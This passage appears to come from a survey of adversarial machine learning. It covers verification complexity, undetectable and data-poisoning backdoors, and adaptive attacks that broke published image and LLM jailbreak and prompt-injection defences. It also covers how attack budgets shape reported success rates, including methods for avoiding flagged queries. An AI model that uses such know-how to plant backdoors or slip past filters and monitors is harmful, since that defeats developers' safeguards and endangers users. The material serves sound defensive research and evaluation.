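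*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes a network that shows why a fast, exact test of robustness would also solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a logical formula. For a formula with 100 yes-or-no variables and 400 clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, about 1,200 nodes are enough to count how many clauses an assignment of ones and zeros satisfies. If every input is one half, the count is 0. An attacker who may change each input by up to one half can reach every assignment from there. If a classifier answers "yes" only when the count is above 399.5, it has an adversarial example at this starting point exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

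Marro and Lombardi compared attacking a network with training a robust one. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier f on an input x asks whether

there is an x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A trainer who wants the classifier to be robust on that input asks whether

there are parameters θ such that, for every x′ within distance ε of x, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x).

The parameters must come from a permitted set, since otherwise the trainer could choose a classifier that gives every input the same label.

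The attacker's question has one quantifier, "there is", and the attacker can easily check a proposed x′ by running the network on it. The trainer's question adds a second quantifier, "for every", because good parameters must resist every attack, so checking them means proving that no attack exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that the trainer's question is complete for Σ₂^P, a complexity class one level above NP, even for a single input. Even a trainer who could solve any NP problem instantly would therefore have no fast general method, unless a widely believed generalisation of P ≠ NP is false.

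### How well do these classes predict practice?

NP-completeness is a poor guide to how much computation a real attack needs, as the spheres example showed. Reductions like the one above can use networks that no one would train, and they show only that no fast method works on every network.

Marro and Lombardi trained networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and used an exact solver to find the nearest adversarial examples. The nearest ones found by a group of standard attacks were, on average, only 2% to 5% farther away. The main experiments, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours. A lighter version of the standard attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer and was about as accurate as the full version.

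The higher complexity class of robust training is therefore only weak evidence about how much computation training takes. Marro and Lombardi argue that the class is still informative, because logical problems with both quantifiers are much harder in practice than problems with one. They conjecture that the asymmetry helps explain why attackers so often break new defences.

Hard cases don't seem to depend on one precise choice of weights, either. According to Wurm, Soltanalian proved, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that adding random noise to every weight doesn't make exact verification easy. But the theorem concerns the worst possible network with noise added, so it is also weak evidence about networks trained on photographs.

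### The size of networks that programs can verify

Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It was tested on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, which was still a benchmark at the 2026 verification competition. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), scaling beyond a few million neurons "remains a challenge".

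The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools, and its benchmarks included the image-recognition network VGG-16 and a vision transformer, a more recent design. But *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes verification as an open problem. A tool scores nothing on a case if it runs out of time, and the time limits for all the cases in a benchmark may total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 100 cases allows an average of at most 3.6 minutes per case.

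These networks are far smaller than the billion-parameter Lipschitz models described earlier, whose certificates don't require exact search. But exact search also works on networks without a built-in Lipschitz limit.

Rounding also complicates exact verification. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round their results, so two correct tools can disagree about an input very close to the boundary between two answers. From 2026, a supposed adversarial example counts against another tool's proof only if the organisers run the network themselves and find that the example satisfies every condition exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different computer or program could still give a different verdict in these borderline cases.

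### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi reverse the asymmetry by having the defender run an attack on each input as it arrives, instead of making the classifier robust in advance. The defender flags the input if the attack finds another input within distance ε that the classifier labels differently.

The method works because distance is symmetric. If an attacker changes a picture x into a picture x′ that is within distance ε and gets a different answer, then x is also within ε of x′. An exact search around x′ will therefore find x, or another picture with a different answer from x′, and flag x′. To avoid this, the attacker has to move farther than ε from x, to a picture whose neighbors within ε all get the same answer as it does. Finding such a picture is Σ₂^P-complete, while the defender's search is only NP-hard.

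This defence also flags any unaltered input whose classification an attacker could have changed. AutoAttack changes the answer of RobustBench's top model from right to wrong on about 20% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, so the defence would flag at least that share of unaltered pictures at the same perturbation limit. The defender would have to send them to a slower system or to a person. An exact search is feasible only for small networks, and a defender who uses an ordinary attack instead loses the guarantee.

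### Backdoors that no fast inspector can detect

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly build in a backdoor and then charge applicants to learn which small changes, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantee approval. The bank won't find the backdoor by measuring the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, because they almost never trigger it.

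In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir define a backdoor as two programs. The first trains a classifier and outputs a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time inspector can tell the resulting classifier from one trained normally. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on whether the inspector can only query the classifier or can also read its full description.

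The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, and it covers every training procedure. The dishonest trainer adds a program that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the program determines the classifier's answer. Without the signing key, no efficient inspector can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But an inspector who can read the code might notice the signature check.

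The white-box theorem covers one method, random Fourier features, which draws many random directions, takes the cosine of the input's position along each, and learns only how to weight the results. The dishonest trainer runs this method correctly on the correct data but draws the directions from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. An inspector who could distinguish these directions from honest ones could also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

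The white-box theorem applies to networks with a single hidden layer. The paper also gives a similar construction for a small ReLU network, based on a different assumption. It leaves open whether such backdoors would survive further training. The signature backdoor can survive it, since any network can be rewritten to give the same answers but no longer change under gradient descent.

### What this means for certificates

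Suppose that a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to a backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example, but no efficient inspector can distinguish that classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient program that certified every honest classifier and no backdoored one would distinguish them. Any efficient certifier must therefore sometimes certify a backdoored classifier or refuse to certify a robust one. An inspector with unlimited computing power can avoid both failures by searching all the nearby inputs.

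Randomized smoothing avoids this dilemma by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version and certifying that version. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyses a similar defence, which removes the effect of any backdoor that makes changes much smaller than the added noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that makes larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop it might make the classifier useless.

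Wurm studied how hard it is to decide whether a network has any trigger that works on every input. When the trigger's values come from a fixed, finite set, this problem is Σ₂^P-complete, one level above certifying robustness in the polynomial hierarchy. This result is independent of the work on undetectable backdoors. It concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how hard the problem is for typical networks, while the undetectable backdoors show that a dishonest trainer can deliberately produce hard cases if the cryptographic assumptions hold. In 2025, Ball and colleagues proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

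### Backdoors planted through training data

Many attackers don't control the whole training process and can only add examples with false labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such attackers can't use a computationally hard problem to hide the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. For the attack to work, the model has to learn this rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn it too by running the same training procedure, so an attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

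Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. When learning the rule required solving a lattice-like problem, both rates stayed at chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. If triggers are rare, finding those examples may be the hardest part. The theorem doesn't apply when the attacker is a trainer who chooses the weights or the random numbers, as in the undetectable backdoors above. The defender therefore needs to know which parts of training the attacker could control.

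### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defence to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The defence builds on a method for correcting programs that are wrong on a minority of inputs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and someone needs x + y. They can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, which gives x + y because u cancels out. Each of the three calculations involves random numbers, so all three are correct about 61% of the time, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong. If they repeat this 201 times with new random values of u, the majority answer is wrong less than one time in a thousand.

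The same idea works on a classifier or predictor if the correct labels have enough structure. For example, if the label is a linear function of the input, the defender can compute the label at one point from the model's outputs at several random points. Each of those points looks like an ordinary input, and a backdoor that affected many ordinary inputs would have lowered the model's measured accuracy. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because it uses only the model's outputs at points near the original, and a dishonest trainer can corrupt all of those outputs.

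Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their defences work when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't have to see the model's weights or assume anything about the model that can't be tested directly, but does have to know that the true labels are close to such a function. Nobody has shown this for labels such as "dog" and "truck", and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

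### Fast and unlimited defenders against the same backdoor

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender could recognise a trigger when it arrives. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger.
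3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If an attacker could choose it, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

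A defender with unlimited computing power does well if ε is small compared with 1/V, where V is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender trains new functions on small random samples of the suspect function's answers. These samples usually miss the few inputs the attacker changed, so most of the new functions behave like f. If most of them disagree with the suspect function on the input being checked, the defender rejects that input. The probability of a mistake is roughly proportional to Vε.

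This training can take exponential time. If a fast learning algorithm exists for the class, a fast defender can use it in the same way. Christiano and colleagues proved that fast defenders fail for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. They assumed that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled efficiently so that no fast algorithm can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The attacker scrambles a random-looking function whose answer at the trigger is reversed. No polynomial-time defender can then do noticeably better than tossing a coin.

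A defender with unlimited computing power would almost never lose this game. If inputs are 128 bits long and a million bits are enough to describe each circuit, V is at most a million. The attacker changes one answer out of 2^128, so the defender's chance of a mistake is below 10^(−30).

However, a defender doesn't always need to learn the function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each route through the tree ends in an answer. If inputs are uniformly random strings and the tree has 1,000 endpoints, at most one input in a million needs 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be at the end of a long route, so the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. This takes no longer than using the tree once. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a fast defence exists for circuits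 with only about log n layers, a class believed to be too hard to learn.

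## Why do defences that pass their own tests fail against stronger attacks?

Most defences for machine-learning models come without a proof. Their designers attack them and report that the attacks failed. This shows only that one attacker failed with particular methods and a certain amount of effort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a single successful attack refutes a defence, while its designers would have to show that no attack can succeed.

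An attack can also fail because of its own flaws. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a language model reads, such as a web page or an email. The researchers tested it with a program that improves its attacks by trial and error. In most set-ups, every attempt scored zero, so the program never had a better attempt to build on. They did not count this in the defence's favour, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

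### What a failed attack is worth in cryptography

Cryptographers have no proofs for practical ciphers either, so they publish each design and let everyone attack it for years. AES, the current US standard cipher, won a public contest that ran from 1997 to 2000, in which rival designers attacked each other's entries. DES had been public for 21 years when EFF's key-search machine defeated it. The cipher doesn't change during that time, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that the same design is secure. Reductions allow schemes built on the same hard problem to share such evidence.

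When a defence for a machine-learning model is new, often only its designers have attacked it. If outsiders attack it later, their results may come too late to matter, because the model has changed or a newer defence has replaced it.

The two fields also define a break differently. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if an attack needs clearly less computation than its stated security level implies, even if the attack is still too large to run in practice. In machine learning, a break is usually an attack that stays within the designers' threat model and succeeds far more often than they reported.

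*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the difference to early research on images. In most of computer security, the best attacks come from human ingenuity. With image classifiers, however, a program that followed the gradient needed little computation and did far better than any person could. Researchers therefore came to test defences by running a standard attack program. This works only if the program suits the defence.

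### Defences that hid the gradient

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of image defences whose designers tried such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

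Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018. None came with a proof, and all were claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. Some included a step that jumps from one value to another, so that the gradient was missing or wrong. Others added randomness, or passed the picture through such a long calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Changes to the picture that would fool the model still existed, but the standard attack, which follows the gradient, could not find them. Using attacks that estimated a usable gradient by other means, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

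One of the six defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at about 8/255 in L-infinity, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the defence made the classifier weaker. The designers had trained the classifier on examples from their own weak attack, so it learned to resist only that attack.

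Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. The best attack its designers ran left it with an accuracy of 32.8%. A stronger attack would have covered many more of the random choices, but they dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

The paper also lists ways to tell when an attack is faulty. If an attacker can change an image without limit, the attack should always succeed. Random guessing should not find errors that a gradient search misses, and an attacker who cannot see inside the model should not do better than one who can. Designers can run these checks even if they haven't thought of the attack that eventually breaks their defence.

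Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, and every one lost much of its claimed accuracy, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Many designers had reused an attack built to break some earlier defence. Others had used an attack that maximised a quantity that did not reliably indicate a wrong answer, so even a perfect search could have failed. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

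No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking AI systems to break published image defences without help. Their best agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. These results are from March 2025, and AI attackers have improved since.

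### Twelve defences for language models

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

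Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter before or after the model, and some relied on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and people.

The table below shows seven of the defences, which the researchers tested on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. In this benchmark, a model uses tools to handle messages, travel and office work while an attacker controls part of what it reads. Each entry gives the percentage of scenarios in which the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded, then the percentage in which the adaptive search succeeded.

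| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON (secret test) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

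On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so any defence tested this way would have got a perfect score. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

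The results for MELON also show that keeping a defence's method secret gives little protection. On a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with full details.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing power it took to break. Their search used little, stopping after 800 queries per scenario. The median number of queries needed for a first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Even at a million billion operations per query, 800 queries come to about 2^60 operations, far fewer than the 2^128 that cryptographers want an attack to require. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also overcome GPT-5 Mini, but they did not try it.

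They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and people beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios where participants could be compared with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people try independently.

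Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences because the study's attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. In these systems, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text cannot add a new action. But they can do only tasks whose steps don't depend on what the model reads.

### Tests in 2026

Some designers have since begun testing against adaptive attacks, which still succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two for several defences on a small open model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

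Other researchers still rely on general-purpose attacks. The defence in *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) labels each piece of text by its source, and it reduced the success rate of a well-known gradient attack from 50.71% to 1.44%. Its designers explain that an attacker cannot change the label by changing the words, so the gradient gives no useful direction. That may be a real barrier, but defences with obfuscated gradients also did well in their first tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also found that gradient attacks did much worse than automated search against models that use tools. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop other kinds of attack.

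*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets from a model. It tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it, no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were a random sample of everything attackers might try, the true success rate would very probably be below 1 in 5,000. But they all came from one attacking system, so the figure doesn't cover methods that this system never tried.

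Public contests have brought the field closer to cryptography's practice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers repeated the contest several times through August 2026. But each round has new scenarios and the latest models, so the rounds do not build up a record for any one system the way attacks on a cipher do.

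By autumn 2026, attacks from these contests rarely worked against the strongest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then ran 16 AI agents at a time, which shared notes as they attacked. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request.

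Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when the attacking agents were copies of Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the attackers were copies of Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Only the attacker's skill differed between the two results at 150 attempts. A developer whose best available attacker was Gemini 3.7 Flash would have reported a perfect result. These rates don't predict how often a real product would do damage, because the requested actions were mostly harmless and the researchers had switched off protections outside the model.

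Developers also use strong attackers to train their models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model with about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. In scenarios from an earlier public contest, it found more successful attacks than the human contestants. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, the company's most resistant model at the time, but Wallace and colleagues still called robustness "far from solved".

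### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier mislabels an image altered within the perturbation budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models no longer has such a clear test of success, although researchers had not solved even the simpler problem of defending image classifiers.

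"Harmful" text has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Jailbreaks have no natural perturbation budget. A model should never give out instructions for a bomb, whatever the prompt, so an attacker may use any text. Searching for a jailbreak is also harder, because text changes in whole words or symbols and the gradient poorly predicts which change will help. Companies often update their models without saying so, which can make a test impossible to repeat.

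Prompt injection is easier to score, since anyone can check whether the model sent an email the attacker asked for. But the attacker can still write any text, and the test needs realistic tools and tasks.

These difficulties can make a reported success rate too high or too low. Many automatic judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it contains nothing harmful. The rate can be too low when a defence filters answers with a program much like the judge. The defence then blocks just the answers the judge would have counted, and gets a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking programs sometimes learned to raise their scores without achieving the real goal, so they checked the successes by hand.

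Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack with typical methods, but they saw little improvement in the worst case. The results of Kurakin and colleagues are better evidence of progress than a low success rate for old attacks. Against the same strong attacker with 320 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1 scenario out of 100 and Gemini 4 Argon in 66.

### Should a defence have to withstand the strongest attacker?

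Athalye and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. A defence that takes ten seconds to break, they say, is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

The best reason for this position is that attacks get easier. Once someone finds a method, others can copy it, and a program can run it against every user of the same model. Kurakin and colleagues measured part of this effect. When copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked the same model with no record of earlier successes, they succeeded in 9 scenarios out of 100. With a collection of strategies that had worked against an older model, they succeeded in 27. A defender who relies on today's attackers being unskilled may lose that protection as soon as someone publishes a better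 attack.

A defence that fails against stronger attacks may still be useful, since cryptography also relies on attacks needing too much computation. Real attackers on language models often work under worse conditions than those in these tests. Dziemian and colleagues let contestants read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single attempt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that attacks tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5. Even Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one part of a larger defence, because filters stop careless or unskilled attackers.

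The comparison with cryptography is imperfect, though, because adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, and nobody knows of a similar setting for these defences. Defenders usually add more layers instead. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak image defences were hardly stronger than their parts, and Nasr and colleagues also bypassed combinations of filters. Kurakin and colleagues still recommend several layers, because training the model is not enough. Layers are more likely to help if they fail for different reasons, as a trained model and a fixed check in program code may do.

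Both positions are reasonable, but they support different claims. Designers who call a defence robust should have to test it against the strongest attacker they can find. Those who say only that it makes attacks harder also need adaptive tests, to measure how much harder. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning enabled from 11.1% to 0.4%. Attackers therefore needed many more tries, though people did eventually get through. Against GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it.

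## How do limits on money, queries and time change a reported attack success rate?

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% after one try, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures for the same system.

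### Targets of mixed difficulty

Researchers usually test an attack on many targets, such as a list of forbidden requests, and some targets are much harder than others. The table compares two invented sets of targets, each with an average success rate of 5% for a single try.

| Tries per target | Every target 5% | Half 9.9%, half 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 55% |
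| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

In the mixed set, the easy targets soon fall and the hard ones hold down the average.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in data from repeated attempts to jailbreak Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini with 159 forbidden requests. For each request, the chance that all k tries failed fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants.

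The share of requests that have not yet succeeded follows a power law in the number of tries when enough requests are very hard. After k tries, most of the remaining requests have a success chance per try below about 1/k. If the share of requests with a chance below p is proportional to p^b, the share remaining after k tries is proportional to k^(−b). With b = 1/2, cutting that share from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many tries. For a single request with a 1% chance per try, cutting the chance that every try fails from 10% to 1% takes only twice as many, 458 instead of 229.

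Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did not follow a power law. None of the requests was very hard to get past it, and the attack succeeded on all of them within the permitted number of tries. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), exponential growth also replaces the power law on other models once the number of tries is large enough. With a finite list of requests, this has to happen eventually, when only the hardest are left. If some requests can never succeed, the rate levels off below 100%.

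Schaeffer and colleagues used this explanation to forecast success at budgets they had not tested. They estimated how one-try success rates were distributed across requests, then calculated the rate for more tries. On synthetic data where the true value of b was known, their estimates had about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the average. The forecast applies only to repetitions of the same attack, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do much better.

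Anthropic has published attack success rates for several numbers of tries. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that accompanies the model. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt-injection attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Safeguards reduced the 200-try figure to 57.1%.

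In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts. A success rate of zero also depends on the number of attempts, because an attack with a 1.5% chance of success per try would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### What a single number hides

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The higher-scoring method collected 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising one, while the rival got a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

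Repeated attempts can make a jailbreak look useful even when the jailbreak adds little. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, and collected 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model with about as many tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

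An average success rate over single tries can also hide a weakness. In other experiments on Llama 2, making the model's answers more random left the average one-try success rate at about 20% for most settings, but raised the success rate for the best of 49 answers. Many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small chance, which an attacker could exploit with 49 tries.

Some reported successes may not be real. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each truly fail half the time, and an automatic judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The reported failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of harmless answers as successes, independently each time, a model that never gave a harmful answer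 would appear to fail on 98% of requests after 392 tries.

The requests themselves may also be harmless. One of the 160 asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly broke them.

### Queries and computation

The number of queries is a natural unit when the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. For gradient-based attacks, researchers count the model's forward and backward passes. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that researchers proposing new attacks have often compared them with older ones using different numbers of passes, which can bias the ranking. They built their benchmark to compare attacks fairly.

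More computation doesn't always help an attacker much. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to choose promising changes and tests some of them at each step. Testing more candidates helped only up to a point, because the attack had already used the gradient to find the most important places to change.

Call counts alone can't show whether an attack that makes many calls to a small model uses more computation than one that makes a few calls to a large model. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, therefore counted the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) needed to create a jailbreak. They compared five attacks on ten open models, all with the same safety instructions and the same filter, which rejected text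 containing very unusual pairs of neighbouring words or word fragments. They adapted each attack to the filter.

The best attack, an automated search over small pieces of text, needed the least computation and succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter. An attack in which a language model rewrote the request succeeded on only 13%. On safety-tuned models, the adapted attacks generally did worse than the originals with the same amount of computation, so the filter did increase the computation needed to succeed.

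Boreiko and colleagues could have used a language model as the filter, but the attacker would then have had to run that model on every candidate. They worried that such a defence would seem strong only because testing it took so much computation.

### Banned accounts

A query that a service recognises as harmful can cost the attacker much more than one that it accepts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give the total cost as

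(all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged).

An attacker whose queries are flagged might have their account suspended. In tests on an image classifier, researchers found that at least half the queries in every existing attack they examined would have been flagged, including 84% in one attack. They redesigned several attacks to send fewer of these queries, though this usually meant sending more harmless ones.

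They then tested one redesigned attack on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original version needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The new version needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta did, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The new attack would therefore be cheaper on such a platform, even though it needs more queries.

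For changes measured by L2 distance, the redesigned attack with the fewest flagged queries cut their number by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000.

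### Expert hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The experts found one in every system they tested, so their success rate with unlimited time would be 100% and would not distinguish the systems.

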